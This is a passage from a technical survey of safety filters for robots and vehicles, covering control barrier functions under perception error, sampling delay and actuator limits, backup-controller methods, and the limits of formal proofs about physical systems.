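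The barrier has to cover commands as well as states. A truck may have driven at 60 km/h for thousands of hours without ever braking fully at that speed, so the data include the state but not the emergency stop. A barrier around the data restrains only the policy, so a gust of wind or another driver can still push the machine into conditions the data don't cover.

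## What if the controller sees the state only through cameras and neural networks?

The truck in Alan and colleagues' road tests received the leader's position by radio, and Pan and colleagues' drone got its own position from a motion-capture system. Most machines have neither, so they estimate their state from sensors such as cameras, often with a neural network, and the filter computes h from that estimate. An error in the estimate is harder to handle than a gust of wind because it makes the filter evaluate h at the wrong state.

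The pendulum is again at rest on the edge of its ellipse, leaning 0.25 rad, but the estimated lean is 0.20 rad. The filter therefore computes h = 0.36 instead of 0 and accepts any torque of at least 3.88 N·m towards upright, although holding the pendulum still takes 4.95 N·m. At the minimum accepted torque, the pendulum falls and the true h drops below zero at about 1.07 per second, while the filter calculates a drop of only 0.07 per second. Of the 1.07 N·m shortfall in torque, 0.97 comes from computing gravity at the wrong angle. The filter allows the other 0.10 because the estimate places the pendulum well inside the ellipse.

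A push of the same strength would move the pendulum, so the next measurement would give a lower h and the filter would command more torque. But a biased estimate can stay biased as the pendulum moves, and the computed h is then higher than the true h for as long as the bias lasts.

### Subtracting the worst case

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, adapt the filter to this problem. Write x̂ for the estimate, and suppose that it is always within a distance r of the true state x. The plant is safe if the command u keeps the margin

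c(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u + α(h(x))

at zero or above. The filter can compute only c(x̂, u), the margin at the estimate.

Lipschitz constants limit how far apart the two margins can be. Let K₁, K₂ and K₃ be the constants of L_f h, α(h) and L_g h. Moving from x̂ to x changes the first term by at most K₁r, the last by at most K₂r, and the middle one by at most K₃r times the size of the command. Therefore

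c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − r·(K₁ + K₂ + K₃‖u‖).

If the filter keeps the right-hand side at zero or above, the true margin is also at zero or above, and the ordinary invariance proof applies to the true state. The filter's constraint becomes

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)·u − r·(K₁ + K₂ + K₃‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

If some command satisfies a strict version of this for every estimate that can arise, h is a *measurement-robust* CBF.

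The constraint includes a term with ‖u‖ because the effect of a command is known only approximately, and the possible error grows with the size of the command. This term makes the constraint non-linear in u, since ‖u‖ is the square root of a sum of squares. A constraint that keeps a multiple of ‖u‖ below a linear expression describes a cone, so the quadratic program becomes a second-order cone program, as in the filter of Buch and colleagues. When u is a single number, ‖u‖ is |u|, and two linear constraints can replace the cone.

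The constraint has a solution in two cases. If |L_g h| is larger than K₃r, strengthening the command adds more to the safety margin than the estimation error can take away, so a strong enough command satisfies the constraint. Otherwise the drift has to satisfy it alone, which requires L_f h + α(h) to exceed r·(K₁ + K₂). Together, these conditions determine the largest error that the filter can tolerate at each state estimate.

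For the pendulum, that error is less than a fifth of a degree of lean. Over the whole ellipse, K₁ is about 60, K₂ about 1.7 and K₃ about 5.7. When the estimate is upright and at rest, the safest state in the set, L_g h and L_f h are both zero and α(h) is 0.2, so the constraint has a solution only if r is below 0.2/61.7, or about 0.003.

This happens because the filter subtracts K₁ everywhere, although K₁ is the steepest slope anywhere in the ellipse. Dean and colleagues start from a sharper condition, which requires a single command to be safe at every state within r of the estimate. At the upright position, that condition would tolerate an error of 0.042, about 13 times as much. They replace it with the Lipschitz version because the sharper one is hard to check and may not fit into an optimisation that runs during operation. They also describe a common practical fix, a slack variable that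 lets the filter violate the constraint slightly, with a large penalty, when the optimisation has no solution. The filter then always returns a command, but it may not meet the safety condition.

A designer should collect the most training images near the states where the tolerance is lowest, which for the pendulum include the upright position. In the error model that Dean and colleagues use, part of the error at a state is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images taken near it, so halving that part takes four times as many images.

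They tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that balances like the pendulum. A model trained on 800 labelled images estimated its position and pitch from a fixed virtual camera. The ordinary filter let the Segway leave its safe set, but the robust filter, which assumed an error bound of r = 0.2, kept it inside. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above that bound, so the theorem did not strictly cover the run.

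### A Segway that stopped at the line

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to a physical Segway. The Segway drove forward at its top speed of 1 m/s and had to stop within 2 m of its starting point, so h = 2 − x, where x is its position.

This h cannot serve as a CBF by itself, because a Segway at the line may still be moving and has to lean back before it can brake. Cosner and colleagues simulate one second of a backup controller from the current state. They count the state as safe if the Segway stays behind the line throughout and ends in a region where the backup controller is known to work. They express these conditions as four barrier functions and apply the measurement-robust constraint to each. The filter ran 250 times a second on the robot's own computer.

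The software in an Intel RealSense T265 camera estimated the position by combining images with motion-sensor data. Wheel encoders and an inertial unit measured the speed, pitch and pitch rate accurately enough that the researchers considered only the error in position. They measured this error with motion capture and chose 0.4 m as its upper bound.

With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed behind the line, but the Segway itself crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, both the estimate and the Segway stayed behind the line. The same happened in a simulation with a constant error of 0.4 m, except that the Segway with the ordinary filter crossed after 3 seconds.

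This demonstrates the failure and the repair clearly, but it is weak evidence for the guarantee. Cosner and colleagues derived some of the Lipschitz constants from the equations. They estimated the others by sampling states in simulation and taking the steepest slope, so the true values may be larger. The 0.4 m bound also comes from measurements.

The Segway is also an easy case for this theory. It moves the same way wherever it stands on flat ground, so an error in position affects only the calculated distance to the line, not the predicted motion. Moving the line back to 1.6 m and using the ordinary filter should work almost as well as the full method. The full method is more useful for an error in pitch, which changes both h and the predicted motion, as with the pendulum.

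A more general way to move the line back is to enlarge the unsafe set by r in every direction and prove that the estimate never enters the enlarged set. The true state then never enters the original set. Jahanshahi and Zamani built barrier certificates this way in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Safety Controllers for Partially-Observable Systems with Unknown Models* (2023). Such a certificate must account for how the estimate changes, which depends on both the estimator and the plant. They treat both as black boxes, test the estimator's next step on a grid of estimates and sensor readings, and use Lipschitz constants to bound how much that step can change between grid points.

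The paper describes the resulting guarantee as holding with 100% confidence, but this is true only if r, which is computed from data, and the Lipschitz constants, which the paper suggests estimating, are correct. The proof also requires the state estimate to start in the permitted starting set, and the estimate may be outside that set even when the true state is inside.

### Can a filter work without knowing the size of the error?

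Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, build a filter that doesn't contain r. Their idea is that a wrong estimate affects the plant only through the command. If k is the filtered controller, the plant receives k(x̂) when it should receive k(x), which is the same as sending the right command and adding a disturbance

d = k(x̂) − k(x).

This disturbance is always matched, so the methods for a push on the input apply. The constraint is

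L_f h + L_g h·u ≥ −αh + γ₁·|L_g h| + γ₂·(L_g h)²,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are positive numbers that the designer chooses. The γ₁ term is the one from the robust barrier, and the γ₂ term is the one from input-to-state safety. If d never exceeds γ₁, the original safe set stays invariant. If d can be as large as D, and D is above γ₁, the guarantee weakens gradually to

h ≥ −(D − γ₁)²/(4γ₂α).

The pendulum's hand-designed controller changes its torque by up to 21.2 N·m per radian of lean, so a 0.05 rad error in measured lean shifts the command by up to 1.06 N·m. If the filter doesn't increase this maximum rate, then with γ₁ = 0.75 and γ₂ = 1 the guarantee is h ≥ −0.12, which enlarges the ellipse by about 6% in every direction. For an error of this size, the measurement-robust constraint has no solution when the pendulum is upright.

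With no limits on the command, any valid CBF works with the new filter, whereas a measurement-robust CBF may not exist. The new filter also pulls the state back from outside the safe set. In a one-variable example that starts slightly outside, the measurement-robust controller lets the state grow without bound once the error is large enough, while the new filter keeps it bounded.

The designer gives up knowing in advance what the filter guarantees. Nanayakkara and colleagues state that r is still needed to calculate whether the original set is safe or how large the enlarged one is. The calculation also depends on how steep the filtered controller is, and raising γ₁ and γ₂ makes the controller steeper. A steeper controller turns the same estimation error into a larger command error, so beyond some point a more cautious setting tolerates less estimation error. The designer has to find a good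 setting by trial, and if the actuators have limits, there may be no setting that works.

All the tests are simulations with errors chosen to make the state look safer than it is. In one, a vehicle has to stay in a corridor that extends 1 m to either side of its centre line. The ordinary filter failed at an error level of 0.1. The new filter kept the vehicle inside up to an error level that depended on the settings. But with γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and an error level of 0.1, the vehicle stayed near the centre line and hardly followed its intended path.

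### Replacing the camera with a generator

The methods so far assume an error bound. Another approach tries to prove something about the images themselves, which requires a mathematical description of what the camera will see at each state. The usual solution is to train a second neural network to generate the images.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a generative model to verify TaxiNet, a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway. The aircraft, a Cessna 208B with a camera on its right wing, moves at 5 m/s. The network estimates the distance from the centre line and the heading error from the camera image, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. The image has only 8 × 16 grey pixels, reduced from 200 × 360 in colour according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based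 Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). These 128 inputs are still far too many for the verification tools, which divide the input space into cells.

The method has four steps:

1. Collect 10,000 images from a flight simulator, with the aircraft up to 11 m from the centre line and up to 30 degrees off course, along one 200-metre stretch of runway.
2. Train a generator that turns the aircraft's state and two extra numbers into an image. The extra numbers stand for variation that the state doesn't determine, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.
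3. Train a smaller network to copy the generator, because the tools can't handle the original.
4. Connect the small generator to TaxiNet. The combined network has four inputs, so the tools can compute the range of steering angles in each cell of states and determine which cells might lead off the runway.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre within a few seconds for every image that a small image generator can produce. That generator approximates a larger one, which approximates the output of a flight simulator for one stretch of one runway in Washington State.

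To see how well the generator covers the simulator's images, they compute the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. They note that an exact match is unlikely, so the proof probably doesn't cover even the training images, only images that resemble them. Extending the proof to every image within the measured distance would require handling all 128 dimensions again.

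Larger scenes are harder to verify. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that the best earlier verifier left 38% of the states undecided in a benchmark where a car must brake for an obstacle. The paper's procedure decides every state with the same generator, and over 80% of states in a colour version that nobody had verified before. A cell of states counts as decided if the procedure either proves it safe or finds a trajectory from it that ends in failure, so these figures are not safety rates.

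They also replace the generator's extra numbers with physical quantities such as lighting, each of which can vary within a stated range. The proof then covers a range of lighting that people can compare with the light outside, whereas a proof using the older generators covers a range of two abstract numbers that correspond to no clear set of conditions. The new generator also reproduces unseen simulator images more accurately than the older ones, with as little as 1/130 of their parameters.

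### Dividing the work with a perception contract

A *perception contract* is a bound on the vision system's error that is tight enough for a safety proof about the rest of the machine, without describing the images. One part of the argument shows that the controller is safe if the error stays within the bound, and another has to show that the vision system meets this bound. The tolerance that Dean and colleagues compute for each state can serve as such a contract. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the idea to aircraft that land using cameras, and earlier work applied it to drones flying in formation.

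A single error bound for all states can make the proof useless. Suppose a camera measures the distance to a wall to within 1 cm from half a metre away, but only to within 50 cm from ten metres away. A contract with one bound for both cases has to use 50 cm, so the robot can't go closer to the wall than half a metre. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) let the bound vary with the state and choose it to suit the proof. In a simulated task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, this gave tighter guarantees than earlier methods, which varied the bound with time.

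The contract makes the problem smaller and easier to test, but someone still has to show, from a finite set of images, that the vision system meets it. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a validation step that tests whether the modelling assumptions hold. The resulting guarantee is nested, with one probabilistic claim depending on another.

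### Planning in a learned state space

For some tasks, the state is hard to define. No short list of numbers describes the shape of a rope exactly, for example. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) represent the state with 5 or 12 numbers that a neural network, the encoder, computes from each camera image. A second network predicts how these numbers and their rates of change will respond to a command. A third network, the classifier, uses the numbers to classify whether the scene violates a constraint.

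Conformal prediction bounds the second network's prediction error. The planner uses this bound to surround each planned path with a tube that should contain the actual path. It accepts a plan only if the whole tube satisfies the classifier and stays where the calibration data lie. The theorem gives a probability that the actual path stays in its tube for the length of the plan. Nath and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability by the number of steps, so this probability covers all the steps together. Pan and colleagues' method for the drone lacked this correction.

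The tests cover three simulated tasks, with about 35 episodes each:

| Task | Constraint | Safe episodes with tubes | With constraints but no tubes | With neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-joint arm | Keep a joint out of a forbidden range | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Moving a cube | Keep the gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Two arms with a rope | Clear an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 54% |

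The tubes clearly help with the cube and the rope, but 35 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 8%. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results. For the rope, Nath and colleagues set the permitted failure probability at 40%, and each plan covers ten steps, or half a second. The theorem therefore guarantees, at best, a 60% chance that the rope stays in its tube for that time.

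The bound on the tube also applies to the learned numbers, not to the rope itself. A path can stay in its tube and still hit the obstacle if the classifier is wrong. The classifier has its own conformal bound, but that bound applies to a randomly chosen image of a violation. The planner searches for paths that the classifier accepts, so it tends to pick paths where the classifier or the motion model is wrong.

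The calibration data may also violate the theorem's requirement that errors during operation be exchangeable with the calibration errors. Nath and colleagues describe the calibration set as held out, but also as built from the same expert runs that trained the models. If the networks saw those transitions in training, their errors on them will tend to be smaller than on new ones, and the tubes will be too narrow. The one test on physical robots, in which two arms stretched a rope, used the planner without tubes, so it did not test the safety method.

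### What if nobody can describe all the images?

All these guarantees depend on some set of images, and nobody can write down the set that a machine will encounter. For the taxiing aircraft, as Katz and colleagues point out, one would have to define every pixel pattern that looks like a runway. There is still no established mathematical model of the range of real images, according to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024). Fog or glare can produce images unlike any in the data. Adversarial patches are worse because they are printed patterns designed to make a network produce large errors.

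If the camera's error exceeds the bound the filter assumes, the Segway can cross the safety line without the filter detecting it. For example, if glare makes the camera report a position 1 m short of the true one, a filter that allows for 0.4 m of error may stop the Segway 0.6 m past the line.

Before the TaxiNet proof, other researchers had found sequences of image noise that could make a taxiing network steer the aircraft off the runway. The proof and the attack can both be valid, because the proof covers only images that its generator can produce, and those don't include that noise.

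Perception contracts let a proof use a limit on the error in the state estimated from images, instead of covering every image. Two numbers, such as the errors in position and heading, are much easier to measure than a set of pictures. But a limit measured in clear weather doesn't apply in fog, so the proof must also state the conditions in which the limit holds.

Stating those conditions is a reasonable way to handle fog and glare. Aircraft already have wind limits for landing, and a proof could similarly cover a stated range of lighting. The generator has to be accurate over that range, and Akinwande and colleagues have tested its accuracy only against simulated images. The machine also has to detect when it leaves the range. In Dean and colleagues' constraint, r can depend on the current image, so the filter could become more conservative as visibility falls, if a runtime monitor can detect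 the change.

The filter of Nanayakkara and colleagues offers some protection without a monitor, because its guarantee weakens gradually as the error grows. This helps when haze adds a few centimetres to the error, but is little help if a patch moves the estimated position of a wall by several metres.

None of these replies deals with deliberate attacks. A conformal bound assumes that new images arise in the same way as the calibration images, and an attacker can deliberately violate that assumption. A second sensor that the same attack can't fool seems more promising. The Segway already had wheel encoders, which matched the motion-capture system so closely over short distances that Cosner and colleagues used them as the true position outdoors. Encoders drift when the wheels slip, but a picture on a wall doesn't affect them. If the filter enforces the robust constraint for both estimates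 at once, the proof requires only one of them to be within its error bound. But a fault in either sensor can then stop the robot, and if the two estimates disagree badly, there may be no command that satisfies both constraints.

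## What do digital timing and actuator limits do to the guarantee?

A real computer reads its sensors at intervals, takes time to calculate, and sends a command that the motors hold until the next one arrives. Motors and brakes also have a maximum output. The invariance theorem does not account for any of this. Engineers usually know the timing and the limits in advance, so they can include them in the proof. Timing mostly requires some extra safety margin, but actuator limits can leave the controller with no safe command.

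### Commands that stay fixed between updates

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 1 m/s and h is its distance from the wall. Between two updates, h can fall by at most its greatest rate of decrease times the update period. The Segway filter that Cosner and colleagues built updates at 250 Hz, or every 4 milliseconds. At that rate, the robot would get at most 4 mm closer to the wall between updates.

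A 4 mm buffer covers only one period, because h could fall another 4 mm after the next update. The filter therefore needs a stricter constraint at every update. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) note in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* that meeting the ordinary condition only at the updates is not enough for safety.

At a lean of 0.1 rad and a speed of 0.37 rad/s, the pendulum is on the edge of its ellipse and falling outward. A torque of −3.21 N·m stops h from falling at that instant. But as the pendulum leans further, gravity's torque on it grows, and the same motor torque is soon too weak. If the motor holds that torque for 0.1 seconds, h drops to about −0.065, compared with about −0.0001 if it holds it for 4 milliseconds.

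The reasoning behind Dean and colleagues' measurement-robust constraint also gives a sufficient margin here, with an old measurement in place of a wrong one. Let c(x, u) again stand for L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u + α(h(x)), which has to stay at zero or above. Let V be the greatest speed at which the state can move and T the period. Until the next update, the state stays within V·T of its measured value. If c has Lipschitz constant K for a fixed command, it falls by at most K·V·T in that time. The filter therefore enforces

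c(x, u) ≥ K·V·T

at each update, and c stays at zero or above throughout the period.

The margin can be far too large. For the pendulum with a torque limit of 20 N·m, K·V is about 2,260. When the pendulum is upright and at rest, the safest state in the set, c is 0.2 whatever the torque. The constraint then has a solution only if T is below 0.09 milliseconds, so the filter would have to run at more than 11,000 Hz to certify even that state.

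Breeden and colleagues reduce the margin by calculating K and V only over the states that the plant can reach within one period. They also derive a different condition. If the second derivative of h is never below −η, then after a time t

h ≥ h₀ + h₀′·t − ηt²/2,

where h₀ and h₀′ are the value and rate of change at the update. Requiring h₀′ ≥ −h₀/T + ηT/2 keeps the right-hand side at zero or above for the whole period. For the same pendulum, η is about 1,370. At 250 Hz, this condition stops h from falling further only when h is below about 0.011, so it gives up very little of the safe set. The strip it gives up shrinks with the square of the period.

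In a third approach, Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, compute a set containing every state that the plant could reach in one period under any available command, and require the chosen command to satisfy the barrier condition at every state in that set. Considering only the states reachable under the chosen command would be less conservative, but the constraint would no longer be linear in u. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a weaker guarantee, that a slightly enlarged set stays invariant if the error from holding the command is small enough.

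All these proofs hold only if T is a true upper limit. If a 250 Hz loop stalls once for 200 milliseconds, the robot travels 20 cm under an old command. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes a similar condition for the Simplex architecture, which is safe only if the backup controller and the decision module run in every control cycle. An operating-system crash that stops either one removes the guarantee, even if both programs are correct.

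### Acting on an old state

Delay usually weakens the guarantee more than sampling does. Suppose the robot locates obstacles with a 10 Hz camera and a neural network that takes 150 milliseconds per image. Each result is 150 milliseconds old when it arrives, and the robot uses it for another 100 milliseconds until the next one. At 1 m/s, the robot moves 25 cm in those 250 milliseconds, compared with 4 mm in one cycle of the 250 Hz loop.

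A latency of 150 milliseconds is realistic for large networks. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports that figure for π0.5, the policy behind AEGIS, and 206 milliseconds for the model SmolVLA. *FASTER* (2026) explains that the controller can start new actions only at the beginning of a control period. With 50-millisecond periods, SmolVLA's delay therefore grows to 250 milliseconds. Running the policy on a separate server typically adds 10 to 15 milliseconds of communication time, according to *Acting While Understanding* (2026).

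A slow policy doesn't have to make the filter slow. If the filter gets fresh measurements and runs in the fast loop, it can correct a late proposal as it would any other poor proposal. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compares ways of making policies cope with stale observations. These methods can improve the robot's performance, but the safety proof doesn't need them. The proof depends on how old the filter's own information is and how long a filtered command takes to reach the plant.

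When that second delay is known, the filter can compensate by predicting the state. Singletary and colleagues assume a delay of n control periods and proceed as follows:

1. Store the last n commands, which the computer has sent but which have not yet taken effect.
2. Starting from the measured state, simulate the plant under those commands.
3. Apply the barrier constraint at the predicted state, where the new command will start to act.
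4. Send the new command, add it to the list and drop the oldest one.

The constraint stays linear in u, and the only extra work is the simulation. The filter cannot affect the first n periods, so the plant must start in a state that stays safe without any input for that long.

Prediction recovers most of the margin if the model is good. If a robot is moving toward a wall at 1 m/s, its controller can calculate that it will be 15 cm closer when the command takes effect. If the speed used is wrong by 5%, the remaining error is less than 1 cm. Prediction is harder for unstable plants because their errors grow. After half a second of prediction, an error of 0.01 rad in the pendulum's measured lean grows to about 0.025 rad and also produces an error of 0.07 rad/s in its predicted angular speed.

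The basic theorem of Singletary and colleagues requires an accurate model. An extension allows prediction errors within a known set if the safe set is robust to them. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) treats the effect of a wrong prediction on the command as a bounded disturbance, much as Nanayakkara and colleagues do with wrong state estimates. Neither method can predict other people's decisions. If someone starts walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s just after the camera takes a picture, they can cover 37 cm before the filter uses a newer picture.

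Singletary and colleagues tested the ordinary and robust conditions on a simulated Segway that had to stay within 0.5 m of its starting point. The ordinary condition worked at 40 Hz but failed at 20 Hz and with a delay of 30 milliseconds, a fifth of π0.5's inference time. The robust condition kept the Segway safe.

### When no available command is safe

Formal guarantees for safety filters generally assume unlimited actuation, as *V-OCBF* (2025) points out. With real limits, the quadratic program may have no solution.

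Consider a car approaching a stationary obstacle at distance D, with

h = D − v²/(2a),

where a is the strongest braking the designer expects. The second term is the stopping distance. At 20 m/s, it is 25 m if the car can brake at 8 m/s², but 50 m if a wet road allows only 4. If the car actually brakes at a rate b, then dh/dt = v·(b/a − 1). On the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, the condition therefore requires b to be at least a.

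Suppose the designer assumed dry-road braking of 8 m/s², but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². At 20 m/s and 25 m from the obstacle, h is zero and the car still counts as safe. Even at full braking, it hits the obstacle at 14 m/s, or about 51 km/h. At this initial speed, the certificate counts every distance between 25 and 50 m as safe although no command can prevent a collision, so it does not guarantee safety on a wet road.

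Even on a dry road, this h already requires full braking at the edge of the safe set, so adding a margin for sampling or delay would require more than the brakes can deliver. If the designer calculates the stopping distance with 7 m/s² instead of 8, the required distance at 20 m/s rises from 25 to 28.6 m, and the filter has 1 m/s² left for corrections.

Full braking can also spin the car when the wheels on one side are on ice, but keeping the braking forces equal on both sides lengthens the stop. In *Braking within Barriers*, Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025) built a filter that allows limited spin and sideways slip so the car can brake harder. They tested it only in simulation, and it requires the driver's steering angle to change slowly.

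Simple position limits have a related problem called *high relative degree*. If the only rule is that a vehicle's position s must not exceed C, the obvious barrier function is h = C − s. Its rate of change, −v, doesn't contain the command, because motors and brakes affect position only by changing the speed. The *relative degree* is the number of times h must be differentiated before the command appears, here two. A common remedy is to differentiate once and use C − s − v/k as the new barrier function, where k is a positive constant. This keeps the speed at or below k times the remaining distance. But with k = 1 per second, a car can drive at 20 m/s only 20 m from the obstacle, and must then brake at 20 m/s². Treating the velocity itself as the command, as AEGIS does, also removes the problem on paper, but an instantaneous change of velocity requires infinite force, as Chen, Jankovic and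 colleagues (2021) point out in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*. The stopping-distance function avoids both problems because it includes the speed and the braking limit.

### Using a backup controller to define the safe set

Few machines have a stopping distance that fits in one formula. The *backup-set method*, which Cosner and colleagues used on their Segway, replaces the formula with a simulation of a trusted backup controller. For a car, the backup controller might brake fully, and the *backup set*, a small region where it can keep the plant safe forever, might be all positions where the car is standing still short of the obstacle. At each update, the filter does the following:

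1. Starting from the current state, simulate the plant under the backup controller for a fixed time, the *horizon*.
2. Check that every simulated state is safe and that the last one is in the backup set. The states that pass this test form the new safe set.
3. Calculate how a small change in the current state would change each simulated future state. This converts the barrier condition on those future states into linear constraints on the present command.
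4. Choose the command closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies all the constraints.

The program always has a solution when the plant's state is in this set, because the backup controller's command is always one. Chen and colleagues prove this by supposing that the plant follows the backup controller now. It then moves along the path that the filter has already simulated, so the predicted states don't change and the rate of change of h at each of them is zero. That satisfies the barrier condition because h is not negative there. The command also respects the actuator limits by design.

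For the car, full braking gives exactly the stopping-distance function above. The horizon has to be long enough for the car to stop, which takes 2.5 seconds from 20 m/s on a dry road and 5 seconds on a wet one. With a 3-second horizon, the filter would limit the car to 12 m/s on the wet road.

The main drawback is computing time. Chen and colleagues measured 1.4 milliseconds for the simulation and 3.6 for the quadratic program on a car model with three state variables. Explicit barrier functions took about half a millisecond. For a drone with 16 state variables, the two steps took 4.9 and 28.3 milliseconds, so the filter could run about 30 times a second. At 10 m/s the drone would fly 33 cm during one calculation, which the timing margins would have to cover. Still, the method can handle the drone model, while the standard way of computing the largest possible safe set stops working at four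 or five state variables.

The filter can check only finitely many simulated instants, which Gacsi and colleagues say may affect the guarantee. Cosner and colleagues account for the time between checks by requiring h to exceed a margin at each checked instant. The margin is the product of half the time step, the Lipschitz constant of h, and the greatest speed of the state under the backup controller. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a greatest speed of 1 m/s, the margin is 5 cm.

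The result also depends heavily on the backup controller. In a lane-keeping example, Chen and colleagues obtained almost the largest possible set with an aggressive controller that also slows the car to a stop, but a clearly smaller one with a gentler controller. *Model Free Barrier Functions via Implicit Evading Maneuvers* (Squires, Konda and colleagues, 2021) shows how a poor choice can affect two aircraft. If the backup is to fly straight, two aircraft heading towards each other count as unsafe at any distance, even hundreds of kilometres. If the backup is a constant turn, the filter can force two aircraft that would have passed each other safely into a large detour that brings them close to the minimum distance.

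### A model of the backup controller

With the backup-set method, much of what must be proved is about the backup controller instead of the policy. Gacsi and colleagues list three requirements: the backup set must lie inside the safe set, the controller must respect the actuator limits everywhere, and it must never let the plant leave the backup set. They note that earlier applications often relied on physical intuition and didn't necessarily verify the third. Their method constructs an ellipsoid small enough that the controller stays below the actuator limits inside it, which makes the third requirement provable.

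The simulation also has to be accurate. If the simulated car brakes at 8 m/s² and the real one at 4, the filter approves the same fatal states as before. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recoverability, Not Invariance* that relying on the model of a fallback controller is still an advantage, because models are least reliable in the aggressive manoeuvres that a policy may attempt. This is a good argument if the fallback behaves gently. But the fallback has to take over in whatever state the policy leaves the plant, so its model must also be accurate at high speed or large angles, at least for the first moments of the recovery.

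Berrueta and colleagues propose switching to the recovery controller once, at a certified moment, with no filtering before that. In 20 simulated drone flights past an obstacle of uncertain size, both their method and a backup-set filter avoided every collision. The average flight took 5.2 seconds with their method and 6.7 with the filter. With an ordinary barrier filter, the drone collided every time, but only because the filter used an obstacle radius of 0.30 m when the real radius was at least 0.66 m.

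Switching seems to have done well here because the recovery controller also flew to the goal. In the open-bag experiment, switching to a backup at the last moment prevented more of the movement than gradual filtering did. The drone proof also holds only for disturbances up to a limit, and some of the simulated gusts exceeded it, so the theorem doesn't explain all 20 successes.

Other recent work extends the backup-set filter. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) covers uncertain parameters, *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) accounts for errors in the state estimate, and *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) enlarges the safe set during operation.

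### What slack does to the guarantee

The usual remedy for a program without a solution is the slack variable that Dean and colleagues also describe, here a number s ≥ 0:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u + s ≥ −αh(x).

The filter minimises (u − k(x))² + ρs², where s is the slack and a large ρ penalises it heavily. Slack lets h fall faster than the original condition allows, by up to s. If s never exceeds some number S, the proof still gives h ≥ −S/α, as with a bounded disturbance. Without that limit, there is no guarantee. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore makes its safety claims conditional on zero or bounded slack, and reports how often slack occurs and how large it is separately from safety violations.

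Slack can weaken the guarantee even when a safe command exists. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a quadratic penalty with any finite ρ generally leaves a little slack whenever the constraint is active. For the pendulum at θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the policy's torque misses the condition by 0.86. With ρ = 100, the filter reduces this shortfall to s = 0.0033. A safer design solves the strict program first and allows slack only if that fails.

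Slack is useful when the plant is already outside the safe set. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) uses it for unmanned boats that start too close together or that wind and currents push towards each other. The controller then separates the boats as well as it can instead of returning no command. The physical limits must stay strict, however. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies slack only to the barrier constraint, so relaxing it cannot produce a command beyond what the motors can deliver.

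On the wet road, slack appears too late to serve as a warning. If the filter assumes that the car can brake at 8 m/s², it still finds a solution with no slack 25 m from the obstacle, and s becomes positive only after h has turned negative. By then the car is at least 25 m past the last point where it could have stopped.

If the plant is still inside a valid backup set, running the backup controller is better than adding slack, because the backup keeps the guarantee if its model is right, whereas slack only limits the damage. Singletary and colleagues run the backup when their stricter sampled-data constraint has no solution near the edge of the set.

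## Can a machine check while running that its model still holds?

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States, after its radar picked up the rising moon. The people who assessed the warning dismissed it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof that the station's software was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

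Such a proof shows that a program meets its specification, and people write both from the same model of the world. If the model leaves out the moon, so do the program and the specification, and the proof still succeeds. Smith therefore prefers the term "relative consistency" to "correctness". He adds that simulation has the same limit.

A specification can also differ from what people want. Smith's example is a program that has to split a number C into A and B so that A × B = C. Given 14, it may return 1 and 14, which is provably correct but useless. Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety, writes in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. Checks during operation can help when the world departs from the model, but they don't help with faulty requirements if they use those same requirements.

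### Can a proof say anything about a physical thing?

James Fetzer's *Program verification* (1988) stated the objection more generally. A proof can establish what an algorithm does, because an algorithm is a logical structure. But a program running on a computer is part of a physical process, and Fetzer concluded that no proof could completely guarantee its performance, even in theory.

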